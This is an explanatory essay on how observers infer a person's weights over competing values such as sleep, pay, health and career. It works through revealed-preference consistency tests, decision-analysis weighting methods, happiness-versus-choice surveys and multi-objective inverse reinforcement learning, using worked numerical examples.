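In an invented example, a charity gives the woman 12 childcare vouchers each month, which she can use either to sleep longer or to go out.

| | Vouchers per hour of sleep | Vouchers per hour out | Her choice | Cost of the other month's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 2 | 2 hours of sleep, 5 out | 9 |
| April | 2 | 1 | 5 hours of sleep, 2 out | 9 |

In March she could have bought April's bundle for nine vouchers and spent the other three on more of both. She chose two hours of sleep and five hours out instead, which showed that she strictly preferred them to April's bundle. In April she showed the opposite preference. If she always wants more sleep and more time out, no fixed set of weights can explain both choices. The logarithmic formula would still give weights for each month. With prices, its weights are shares of spending, so the weight on sleep would be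 0.17 in March and 0.83 in April.

If she had instead bought six hours of sleep and three hours out in March, and three hours of sleep and six hours out in April, there would be no violation, because each month's bundle would have cost 15 vouchers in the other month. Her weight on sleep would have been 0.5 in both months.

Checking pairs of choices like this one is enough to detect any violation when there are only two goods. With three or more, a longer chain of choices can be inconsistent even if every pair is consistent.

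Economists use this axiom in particular because of Afriat's theorem. A utility function assigns each bundle a score, with higher scores for having more. The theorem states that a finite set of choices from ordinary budgets satisfies GARP if and only if there is such a function under which every choice was the best one available. An observer can therefore test for stable weights without assuming logarithms or any other formula.

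The theorem has to assume that more is better, because a person who was indifferent between all bundles could choose anything, and no set of choices would fail the test. This assumption fits sleep poorly, since a ninth hour is worth nothing to our woman and a fifteenth would be unwelcome. Seror (2024), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, extends the theorem to people who have an ideal amount of each good and try to get as close to it as they can. In his experiment, 469 French respondents rated two policy priorities, first freely and then in 19 rounds in which a higher rating for one forced them to change the other. On average, a single ideal point could explain 82 percent of a person's rounds.

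### Why an ordinary diary always passes

An ordinary time diary can never violate GARP. An hour counts the same whatever she does with it, so every possible day adds up to 24 hours. She could always have chosen any other day, but none would have left her with time to spare. Her choices therefore never reveal a strict preference, and GARP only rules out contradictions that involve one. If she slept four hours on Monday and eleven on Tuesday, we could explain both nights by saying that she doesn't mind which she gets.

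Changing the total number of hours she has to divide does not help either. If her employer cut her hours and she had 16 hours to divide instead of 15, an extra hour of sleep would still take an hour from something else. None of her later choices would have been possible with only 15 hours, so her earlier choices could not contradict them. A change like this can distinguish between the logarithmic formulas above, but it cannot test whether her preferences are stable.

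The test requires a change in the price of sleep relative to other activities. Wage changes have only a small effect. In the earlier example, doubling the hourly wage moved the price of sleep from 83 to 91 percent of the price of leisure. With relative prices this similar, only a few pairs of choices would contradict each other, and most people would pass whether or not their preferences were stable. Researchers who want a demanding test therefore set the prices themselves.

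### Testing choices over money

Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this with 1,182 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), a working paper that appeared in the *American Economic Review* a year later. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid the participant a quarter of a euro for each point in that round's winning account. Splitting the points evenly guaranteed a payment, while putting more in the account with the better exchange rate raised the average payment, so participants had to trade off safety against profit in each round.

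Few people are perfectly consistent over 25 rounds, so the researchers measured how far each person was from satisfying GARP. Each person's score is the fraction to which all budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. The person in the vouchers example scores 0.75, because with nine vouchers instead of 12 she could no longer have bought the other month's bundle and had any left over. The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. More rounds make the test harder, but in an earlier laboratory experiment with 50 rounds, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

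People with higher incomes and more education were somewhat more consistent, and older people were less so. Choi and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, even after they controlled for income, education and other differences between households. This is only a correlation, but it held up when they added many other controls. They interpret the score as a measure of how well people make decisions in general.

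A person can get a low score without choosing badly. Choi and colleagues point out that something the observer cannot see may have changed the person's preferences between choices. The woman's baby may have been healthy in March and teething in April, so each choice could have been right at the time. This risk is small in an experiment that people finish in one sitting, but much larger with diaries from different weeks, especially for sleep, since how much a person needs tonight depends on how much they got last night.

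### Testing moral compromises

The same test works when the goods are moral values. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults about an imaginary war that one country is certain to win. If that country bombs the other's civilians, the war will end sooner and fewer soldiers will die. Participants said how many civilians it would be morally right to sacrifice.

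In one scenario, six million soldiers and three million civilians were at risk, and each civilian killed would save two soldiers. Participants could spare every civilian, save every soldier, or choose one of two compromises. Across 21 scenarios, the researchers varied the number of people at risk and the number of soldiers who would die for each civilian spared, which ranged from 1.17 to 7. Each participant answered all 21 scenarios twice, once with conscripted soldiers and civilians who opposed the war, and once with either volunteer soldiers or civilians who supported the war.

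Seventy-one percent of participants chose a compromise at least once. In the version with conscripts and unwilling civilians, 71 percent of all participants never violated GARP. Some of them had given the same extreme answer every time, which can never produce a violation, but 59 percent of the people who compromised had no violations either. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations, and those whose random answers matched the real participants' average response to each scenario had a median of 45. Even among simulated participants who were consistent except for one random slip, only 39 percent had no violations.

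Guzmán and colleagues then fitted a formula to the average answers. The weight on civilians is the share of the survivors who would be civilians if sparing each civilian meant exactly one more soldier died. It was 0.61 when both groups were unwilling, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. The formula's other number, the elasticity of substitution, measures how strongly people respond to the exchange rate, and it was about 2. With that elasticity and a weight of 0.61, people would save about 43 percent of the soldiers when each civilian death saves 1.17 of them, and about 81 percent when each saves 7. Under a weighted sum of logarithms, the elasticity is 1 and the percentage would be the same in every scenario. The researchers could estimate the elasticity only because they varied the exchange rate. In an ordinary diary the rate is always one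 hour for one hour, so the observer has to assume the elasticity.

These weights are averages and may not describe any individual. Averaging people who would spare every civilian with people who would save every soldier would also produce an apparent compromise. The weights also depended on the story: 78 percent of participants answered differently in their two versions, though most of them were consistent within each version. The researchers conclude that people construct their weights for the occasion. If they are right, a person could pass the test perfectly and still have different weights a few days later.

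The researchers see the results as evidence against psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that an emotional alarm forbids harming bystanders while conscious reasoning favors saving the most lives. They argued that these two processes could not produce compromises. Greene responded that his theory does not deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), the team answered that the theory still cannot explain compromises that are consistent with each other.

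Part of their argument is too strong, because an inflexible rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP. They say that no such rule can, and that conscious reasoning could not either, because people would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between options. But suppose someone always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers. Her choices maximize a sum of logarithms with equal weights, so she never violates GARP, except perhaps through rounding or in the six scenarios that offered only extremes. She doesn't have to remember any of her earlier answers, and she may not have weighed anything. The average participant did not follow this rule, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian killed saved more of them. Some individuals may have followed it, and their GARP scores would not reveal that.

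### Why consistency does not rule out bias

The same is true of money and time. Choi and colleagues note that people may handle a complicated problem by adopting a simple rule, in which case the preferences we infer from their choices may not be their real ones. A person who goes to bed when the late news ends, whatever else is happening, could look perfectly consistent without comparing sleep with anything else.

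Consistent choices can be plainly bad. Suppose a participant in the Dutch experiment always puts every point in the blue account. Her choices satisfy GARP perfectly, since someone who cared only about the blue account would do the same. But both accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue is more expensive, she could have had a larger prize with the same chance of winning by choosing the other account. About 2.5 percent of participants almost always put everything in one account.

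To detect this kind of mistake, the researchers added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. Someone who cares only about the money should be equally happy with either version, so the combined choices should still be consistent. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This check was possible because the researchers knew that participants ought to care about money and that the accounts were interchangeable. Nobody has comparable knowledge about an hour of sleep and an hour with friends. A woman who always underestimates the harm of short nights by half can satisfy GARP as well as one who judges it correctly.

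An experiment on sleepiness shows that consistent choices can guarantee little. In *Sleepiness, Choice Consistency, and Risk Preferences*, Castillo, Dickinson and Petrie (2014) recruited 202 people who were naturally most alert either in the morning or in the evening. They randomly assigned each person to a session at 7:30 a.m. or 10 p.m., so some took part at a good time of day for them and others at a bad one. Everyone then made 50 choices between two accounts, as in the Dutch experiment.

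The people who came at a bad time reported being sleepier, but they were just as consistent. Among them, 83 percent scored above 0.9, compared with 78 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But they took more risks. The sure sum they treated as equal to a gamble, as a share of the gamble's average payout, was 4.4 percentage points higher. When Castillo and colleagues looked only at the most consistent participants, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, which they attributed to the smaller sample. If sleepiness changes how people weigh safety against profit, an observer could infer one set of weights from a person's choices at 10 p.m. and another from her choices the next morning, and both sets of choices could pass the consistency test.

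## Asking people for their weights

Decision analysts ask people about trade-offs instead of inferring their weights from a diary. Some of these trade-offs never come up in an ordinary day, such as how much salary an extra hour of sleep is worth. The standard account of the method is *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

Suppose the woman has offers for two jobs that differ only in sleep and pay. One pays $80,000 a year and lets her sleep 7.5 hours on work nights. The other pays $140,000 and lets her sleep six.

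### When values can be added up

The simplest formula gives each job a score for sleep and a score for pay, and adds them:

value of a job = weight on sleep × sleep score + weight on pay × pay score

Each score runs from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best, and the weights add up to 1. In this formula, which analysts call the additive form, sleep and pay are the attributes of the jobs. Machine learning researchers often combine several rewards in the same way.

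With three or more attributes, the additive form fits a person only if the trade-off they make between any two doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Keeney and Raiffa call this condition mutual preferential independence. Suppose some jobs require her to drive to work and others are near a train station. She might give up $30,000 for the extra sleep if she had to drive, because driving while tired is dangerous, but only $15,000 if she could doze on the train. Then no single pair of weights on sleep and pay describes her.

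With only two attributes, the additive formula needs a different condition. Suppose that when she sleeps six hours, she would give up $10,000 for another half-hour at a salary of $80,000, and $15,000 at a salary of $120,000. Suppose also that when she sleeps seven hours and earns $80,000, she would give up $10,000 for another full hour. The formula then implies that when she sleeps seven hours and earns $120,000, she would give up $15,000 for the full hour. If she says $25,000, the formula does not fit her.

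The additive form also restricts her preferences between gambles. Suppose one coin toss gives her either long nights of sleep and high pay or short nights and low pay, and another gives her either long nights and low pay or short nights and high pay. Both offer an even chance of each salary and each amount of sleep, so she must like them equally. Many people would probably prefer the toss that guarantees them one good thing. Keeney and Raiffa can represent such a preference by adding a term that multiplies the two scores.

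### Swing weights

If the additive form is a reasonable fit, the analyst still has to find the weights. Swing weighting does this by asking about changes from the worst level of an attribute to the best:

1. The woman imagines a job with the worst of both attributes, which is six hours of sleep and $80,000.
2. She may raise one attribute to its best level. She picks pay, so the swing from $80,000 to $140,000 gets 100 points.
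3. She judges the swing from 6 to 7.5 hours of sleep against that one and gives it 60 points.
4. The analyst divides by the total of 160, which gives weights of 0.625 on pay and 0.375 on sleep.
5. She scores the levels in between. She says that seven hours would give her 80 percent of the benefit of the full sleep swing, and $110,000 would give her 60 percent of the benefit of the full pay swing.

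If she has only two offers, step 2 is the choice between them, and the rest is unnecessary. The weights become useful when she gets a third offer, with seven hours of sleep and $110,000. It scores 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.675. The high-paying job scores 0.625 and the job with the most sleep scores 0.375, so she should take the new one.

Suppose she adds a fourth job, with good pay but only 4.5 hours of sleep. She would never take it, but adding it doubles the range of sleep from 1.5 hours to three. If she would lose 140 points by falling from 6 hours to 4.5, the whole sleep swing is now worth 200 points, against 100 for pay. The weight on sleep must rise from 0.375 to 0.67, although she feels the same about every job. The sleep scores change too. Six hours now scores 0.7 because it is no longer the worst level, and seven hours scores 0.94.

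| Job | Value with the new weights | Value if she keeps the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 hours, $80,000 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 7 hours, $110,000 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 6 hours, $140,000 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

If she thinks of her weights as fixed facts about herself and keeps the old ones, she takes the wrong job.

People do make this mistake. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) varied the ranges and found that people adjusted their weights too little. How much the weights change also depends on how people are asked. In the two experiments mentioned earlier, direct ratings of importance did not change with the range, swing weights did, and weights from explicit trade-off questions changed most.

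In a trade-off question, the analyst might ask her what salary would make a job with six hours of sleep exactly as good as the one with 7.5 hours and $80,000. By her own scores, she should say $110,000, because the $30,000 raise and the extra 1.5 hours of sleep are each worth 60 points. If she says $130,000, the analyst can point out the conflict and ask her to think again. This chance to correct an answer is an advantage of interviews over diaries.

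### Splitting and prominence

The way an analyst lists the attributes can also change the weights. In theory, if the analyst replaces "sleep" with "alertness at work", "mood" and "long-term health", the weights on the three parts should add up to the old weight on sleep. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) found that people gave an attribute more total weight when the list described it in more detail. Researchers call this the splitting bias.

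One plausible cause is that people start by spreading weight evenly over the list and then adjust too little. An even spread gives sleep half the weight if the items are sleep and pay, but three-quarters if sleep is split into three items. A sleep researcher and a recruiter who each wrote their own list could therefore get different weights from the same woman, even if neither asked a leading question.

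Choosing and matching can also produce different weights. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programs. One would limit annual deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the programs, 67 percent picked the safer one. Other people matched the programs by filling in a missing cost to make the two equally good. Only 4 percent of them gave a figure that implied a preference for the safer program.

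The researchers called this the prominence effect. When people choose, they tend to pick the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, and when they match, they consider the amounts more closely. A woman who believes sleep matters most could therefore name $110,000 as the matching salary, which implies she should take the job paying $140,000, but then choose the job with more sleep. Her two answers imply different weights, and neither is obviously mistaken.

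### Inferring weights from many small choices

Choice experiments, which market researchers usually call conjoint analysis, do not ask about weights at all. Participants choose between pairs of options whose attributes the researchers vary systematically. The researchers then find the weights that make the observed choices most probable, usually with a formula such as:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

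Here d is the value of A minus the value of B. Suppose the weights that best fit the woman's many choices are 0.8 for each hour of sleep and 0.3 for each $10,000 of salary. The job with more sleep gains 1.2 for its extra 1.5 hours and loses 1.8 for paying $60,000 less, so d is −0.6 and she has a 35 percent chance of choosing it.

The ratio of the weights means she would give up about $27,000 of salary for another hour of sleep a night. The size of the weights also depends on how consistent she is. If she answered more carelessly, both weights might be half as large, and her chance of choosing the job with more sleep would rise to 43 percent, but the hour would still be worth $27,000. Since these weights are per hour and per dollar, they should not change with the range of the attributes.

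Comparing the weights people report with the weights inferred from their choices tests their self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had Americans make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they reported how much weight they had put on each attribute. For the average person, the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted the choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between real movies and then had to watch the trailer for one of them.

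That is better than experts expected. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

People might do well on this test just by knowing what most renters want, or by remembering what they chose. The researchers therefore showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for guessing the weights accurately. The observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, so the participants seem to have known something that their choices did not show.

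About half of the participants choosing homes used only one attribute, so they only had to say which one. Without these participants, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Across all the studies, only 40 percent of people were best described by a full weighted sum, and the rest took shortcuts such as ignoring most of the attributes. People were worse at describing their method than their weights. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing.

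*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, is less encouraging. It compared how important people said each of seven attributes was with the weight that attribute had in their choices, and the correlations averaged only 0.39. Using people's stated weights in place of the weights inferred from their choices would have changed 16 percent of 2,828 decisions.

Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, while the school study compared people on each attribute. A renter may know that price matters more to her than the kitchen without knowing whether she cares about kitchens more than other renters do. The school study also asked people to rate importance, and people tend to do this without considering how much the options differ on each attribute. Finally, the participants choosing homes were told to notice how they were choosing and described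 it soon afterwards, whereas people rarely pay such close attention when they decide, for example, to stay up late.

Another check compares groups. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 3,000 Americans to rate their well-being and then report how much weight they had given to areas of life such as health, family and income. The reported weights correlated with trade-offs that an earlier survey had estimated from people's stated choices. This suggests that people did not simply make the weights up, but it cannot show how well any one person knows their own weights.

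### The price of an hour in bed

Researchers can also ask people to put a price on sleep. The survey that found that higher earners want more money to give up sleep covered 455 US adults. According to Neuroscience News' *The Cost of Sleep*, it had eight questions about paying for better sleep and eight about accepting money to lose it, over periods ranging from a single hour to an hour every night for life. Older people asked for less money to lose sleep.

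The answers to the two sets of questions formed separate factors, so they did not all reflect one underlying price. Someone with consistent preferences could also give two prices, because an extra hour of sleep is usually worth less than the hour before it. An analyst who asks for "the value of an hour of sleep" has to specify which hour.

People's answers also depend on the time of day. In *Temporal Dynamics of Sleep Value* (Pattillo, 2026), an undergraduate honors thesis at Brigham Young University, 90 students answered hourly surveys over 24 hours that asked how much they would pay for sleep. The average was highest at 2 a.m. ($24.28) and lowest at 5 p.m. ($3.94). Students offered more when they wanted to sleep and less when they planned to stay awake.

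A sixfold difference need not be inconsistent, because sleep at 2 a.m. is a different good from a nap before dinner, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a single weight. If the woman plans her evening at 5 p.m., she may put a low price on sleep and agree to a late film, and by 2 a.m. she would pay six times as much to be in bed. The thesis also found that lasting differences between students, including how much money they had said they would want for losing sleep, predicted their offers. Her price therefore probably reflects both a stable attitude and her state when asked. The night figures may also be higher than usual, since students had to be awake to answer.

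### What would make you happier, and what would you choose?

All these methods assume that people know which question they are answering. The two jobs in this section come from the survey on happiness and choice by Benjamin and colleagues. The figures given earlier came from patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver. The researchers surveyed 1,066 of these patients, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. The table gives percentages among people who answered both questions and leaves out the 8 percent of students who expected to be equally happy in either job, an answer only students could give.

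| | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier with more sleep, would choose it | 58 | 74 | 29 |
| Happier with more money, would choose it | 29 | 18 | 46 |
| Happier with more sleep, would choose the money | 12 | 7 | 23 |
| Happier with more money, would choose the sleep | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people in every sample would choose the job they expected to be happier in. Almost all the others would choose the job that paid more. Among students who thought the job with more sleep would make them happier, 44 percent would still take the higher-paying one, compared with 17 percent of patients who thought the same and 9 percent in the national sample. The researchers suspect that the telephone survey used for the national sample was harder to follow, so more people gave the same answer to both questions to save effort.

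Asking both questions together might have suggested to people that their answers should differ, so the researchers also asked separate groups just one question each. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the paper, reports that 66 percent of students asked only about choice chose the high-paying job, while 46 percent of those asked only about happiness expected that job to make them happier. This 20-point difference is nearly as large as the one found when each student answered both questions.

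The exact wording mattered more. According to the web appendix by Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2011), 18 percent of patients would take the money despite forecasting that the other option would give them "a happier life as a whole". When the forecast was about being satisfied with life, only 5 percent would, and chance could explain why this group differed in size from the group who would turn down the money against their forecast. Some of the apparent conflict between happiness and choice may therefore come from people understanding the word "happier" narrowly.

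To check the method, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to choose between a free apple and a free orange, a choice in which little besides enjoyment was at stake. Only 5 percent would choose the fruit they expected to make them less happy, and they were about evenly split between the two fruits.

In another question, students imagined having an especially good time with friends late at night and chose whether to stay another hour and be tired all the next day. Most would stay and thought it would make them happier. But 17 percent would stay although they expected to be happier if they went to bed, and 6 percent would go to bed although they expected to be happier if they stayed. As with the jobs, students who chose against their expected happiness more often gave up sleep than chose it, but the split was less one-sided.

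These percentages also depend on the terms of the offer. In another question, patients chose between a career as an artist, which paid $40,000 and left a lasting legacy, and a career that paid more but left no legacy. When the better-paid career offered $42,000, 3 percent chose against their own forecast of their well-being. When it offered $80,000, 17 percent did. Across four salaries, 24 percent did so at least once. Similarly, some people who would take the job with more sleep at the salaries given in that question might give up happiness for money if the job with less sleep paid $200,000.

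### Other values or wrong choices

If people's choices reflect what they want, these results mean that happiness is one of several things they value. The researchers also asked students how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Students who expected the same happiness from two jobs were more likely to choose the job they expected to give them more sense of purpose, and physical comfort and their family's happiness also helped to predict their choices. For the late night with friends, the other aspects that predicted choices were health, control over life and avoiding boredom. A student can therefore have a good reason, such as her health, to go to bed even when she knows she would enjoy staying up more.

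Across all ten student questions, predicted happiness had a coefficient of 0.46 and sense of purpose, the next highest, had 0.12. These coefficients are not a reliable measure of the students' weights, because students chose between "definitely", "probably" and "possibly" better. Their answers show how sure they were, not how large a difference they expected. A student who is certain that a job would make her slightly happier gives the same answer as one who is certain it would make her much happier. Swing weighting was designed to avoid this problem.

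Those choices were imaginary, but the same four economists studied real ones in a follow-up, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 US medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training posts to the national matching program. The students' rankings implied substantially different trade-offs between features such as prestige than their forecasts of their own well-being did.

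*Do People Seek to Maximize Their Subjective Well-Being?* (2015) concludes instead that close to 90 percent of people do, and that satisfaction with life is the best candidate for what they maximize. Its survey asked people to rate their well-being and then to say whether they could think of changes in their lives that would raise the rating. People who were giving up well-being for other goals should find such changes easily. But people may also fail to think of a change because they are used to their lives, or because few changes are open to them. The two surveys' results are also closer than they look, since choices matched forecasts 83 percent of the time across all the questions in the earlier survey.

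Psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues take choices like these as evidence of mistakes. They think people making a choice give too much weight to things they can count and too little to how they will feel, a habit the researchers call lay rationalism. A $60,000 difference is easier to see and defend than the effect 1.5 more hours of sleep would have on a Tuesday afternoon. The survey fits this explanation, since in all seven questions where one option offered more money, people favored the money more when choosing than when predicting their well-being. But we would expect the same result if people wanted money for purposes other than their own happiness.

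Asking people whether their choices were mistakes helps only a little. When the researchers asked students about any choices they had made against their own happiness, 7 percent called them mistakes and 23 percent thought they would regret them. Someone who overrates money without realizing it would answer no to both questions.

The survey also asked patients and students which option they would want themselves to choose. Across all the questions, including those about sleep, this differed from what they thought they would choose in 28 percent of cases. Some of these people may have expected their self-control to fail, like the woman who plans to be in bed at ten but knows she won't be. Others may have named the option they thought they ought to prefer. Which answer should count when the two conflict is partly an ethical question. But aspects of life other than happiness still helped to predict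 which option people wanted themselves to choose, so a lack of self-control cannot explain the whole gap between happiness and choice.

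## Learning weights over several rewards

If the woman stays up until one, she starts work tired the next day and may then have to choose between finishing a report and going to bed on time. The methods described so far treat each choice separately, but inverse reinforcement learning can handle sequences in which each choice affects later options.

### Inferring a reward from behavior

The researcher gives the program a list of situations, the actions possible in each, and where each action tends to lead. A situation might be "11 p.m., tired, report unfinished", and the actions might be going to bed or continuing to work. The program then searches for a reward function under which the person's actions would earn the most total reward over time. A rule for acting in every situation is called a policy, and a record of situations and actions is called a trajectory.

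Many reward functions fit the same behavior. If every action earned zero, for example, every policy would be equally good, so a reward of zero everywhere explains anything she does. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) describes a common response, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that behavior is as random as it can be while still fitting the data. In simple cases this leads to the softmax model of choice:

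probability of an option = e^(value of that option) / sum of e^(value) over all options

With two options, this is the formula from the choice experiments above. Someone who values three options at 7, 7.5 and 6 points would choose them about 33, 55 and 12 percent of the time. In a chain of choices, an action's value includes the rewards likely to follow from it.

Under softmax, mistakes are random, and mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The model also assumes that people can always compare two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* by letting people answer that they cannot compare the two.

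### One reward for each value

A single reward for working late does not show how much of it comes from ambition and how much from a dislike of going to bed. Researchers who want separate weights therefore give each value its own reward function and combine the rewards into one number, usually with a weighted sum. They call this step scalarization. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, assumes that everyone faces the same features of the world but that each person has private weights on them.

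Suppose the woman can choose among three daily schedules, and we know how good each is for her health and for her career, on a scale from 0 to 10. Let w be her weight on health and 1 − w her weight on career.

| Schedule | Health | Career | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 + 6w |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 − w |
| C | 2 | 10 | 10 − 8w |

She chooses B. If she always picks the best schedule, B must be at least as good as A, so 8 − w ≥ 4 + 6w, and w is at most 4/7 (about 0.57). B must also be at least as good as C, so 8 − w ≥ 10 − 8w, and w is at least 2/7 (about 0.29). Her weight on health could be anywhere in that range. She may value a point of career more than twice as much as a point of health, or she may value a point of health somewhat more.

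If she never made a mistake, watching her choose B every day for a year would not narrow the range. Under softmax, her mistakes would narrow it, because how often she chooses A and C depends on her weight. The softmax example used the values of A, B and C when w is 0.5, so a woman with that weight would choose A on about 33 percent of days and C on about 12 percent. If w were 0.43, she would choose A and C on about 21 percent of days each. With enough days, an observer could work out both her weight and how consistently she chooses.

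This works only if her mistakes are random. If her phone keeps her up and makes her choose C more often, the program will attribute some of those late nights to a stronger interest in her career.

### A reasonable choice that no weights explain

Now suppose B scores only 5 for health and 7 for career. B is still on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one value without being worse on another. A is better than B for her health but worse for her career, and C is the reverse.

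The weighted sum for B is now 7 − 2w. B is at least as good as A only if w is at most 0.375, and at least as good as C only if w is at least 0.5, so no weight satisfies both conditions. Whatever the weight, either A or C beats B by at least 0.43 points, so a program that uses weighted sums has to treat her choice as an error.

How it does so affects the result. Softmax with non-negative weights gives B at most a one-in-three chance. If she chooses B every day, the best fit sets both weights to zero, as if she had no preferences and picked schedules at random, even though her choices are perfectly consistent.

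Another approach, used by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, is to limit how far each observed person's behavior may fall short of the best, and keep every reward function that respects those limits. Suppose we allow the woman to fall short by half a point. When B scores (7, 8), the allowance widens the range for w to between 0.21 and 0.64. When B scores (5, 7), the range is 0.42 to 0.44. This second range is narrow because hardly any weights come close to explaining her choice, not because the measurement is precise.

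She may be making an error. If she alternated between A and C, she would average 6 for health and 7 for career, which is better for her health than choosing B every day and no worse for her career. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that when people can mix policies in this way, they need only the options a weighted sum can select and mixtures of those options. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that if only long-run averages matter, even someone with a more complicated rule can do as well as possible by mixing a few fixed policies, at most one for each value, so she would need no more than two schedules to balance health and career.

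But a long night followed by a very short one may be worse for her than two moderate nights, even if the average score is the same. Her employer may also insist on regular hours. In either case, alternating can't replace B, and B may be the right choice for her.

A weighted sum also has trouble explaining mixtures. If she alternates evenly between A and C, the program can infer that w is 0.43, the only weight at which the two are equally good. But every mixture of A and C is also equally good at that weight, so that weight cannot explain why she divides her days evenly instead of choosing A four days out of five.

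### Rules other than a weighted sum

One alternative is the Chebyshev rule, which starts from an imaginary schedule with the best score on every value, here (10, 10). For each real schedule, it multiplies the shortfall on each value by that value's weight and keeps the larger result. The schedule with the smallest result is best. With equal weights of 0.5, A gets 3, B (5, 7) gets 2.5 and C gets 4, so B is best. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends the rule because it can reach the whole Pareto front, including options that a weighted sum misses.

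The weighted sum of logarithms used above for diaries can also select the (5, 7) schedule. The table shows which weights on health would lead her to choose B under each rule.

| Rule | B scores (7, 8) | B scores (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.29 to 0.57 | None |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 0.15 to 0.66 | 0.28 to 0.45 |
| Chebyshev | 0.20 to 0.67 | 0.27 to 0.55 |

The more flexible rules explain more choices, but when B scores (7, 8) they leave her weight less certain. The weights in different rows also measure different things. Under Chebyshev, a weight of 0.5 means she minds a point of shortfall equally on either value, but only the worse shortfall counts. As with the formulas for diaries, one choice is not enough to tell which rule she uses.

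Non-linear rules are also harder to compute with. Reinforcement learning programs usually add up rewards one step at a time. This suits a weighted sum, where a night's contribution doesn't depend on what happened earlier in the week. With logarithms of the weekly totals, an hour of sleep is worth more after three short nights, so the program has to keep track of the past. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that most problems with several objectives cannot be expressed as a single reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

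Noisy data also make the estimate of her total value too low on average. Suppose her nights score 2 or 10 for health with equal probability, so the true average is 6. An estimate from one night is right on average, but its logarithm averages 1.50, while the logarithm of 6 is 1.79. A program can reduce this error by averaging more nights before taking the logarithm, but that requires more data. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that controls the error, so that halving the distance from the best policy takes about four times as many samples, the usual rate for problems with one reward.

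Other attempts have gone less well. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every non-linear variant tested made training unstable. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested weighted sums and the Chebyshev rule on a standard problem in which a submarine looks for treasure and more valuable treasure is farther away. They trained the program separately with each of 11 sets of weights. With both rules, it often lost good solutions it had found earlier in training, and it favored some parts of the Pareto front over others.

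These studies are about finding the best policy once the rule and weights are known. Inferring weights is usually harder, because many programs have to find the best policy for each set of weights they try.

### Two tests on simulated agents

The example gave scores for health and career, but in practice somebody has to work them out. Two recent papers from overlapping teams propose methods for learning both the scores and the weights. The first, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), starts with a list of named values and assumes that people broadly agree on what each one means.

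The program defines each value using pairs of trajectories rated for how much better one is than the other on that value alone. The softmax formula converts each rating into a difference in scores. If an expert rates schedule A over schedule B for health at 0.95, for example, A's health score must be about 3 points higher. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these ratings. With enough linked comparisons, its scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which does not affect any choice.

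Knowing only the order of the scores would not be enough. Health scores of 10, 7 and 2 put the three schedules in the same order as scores of 10, 3 and 2. But with the original career scores, some weights give B the highest weighted sum under the first set of health scores, and none do under the second.

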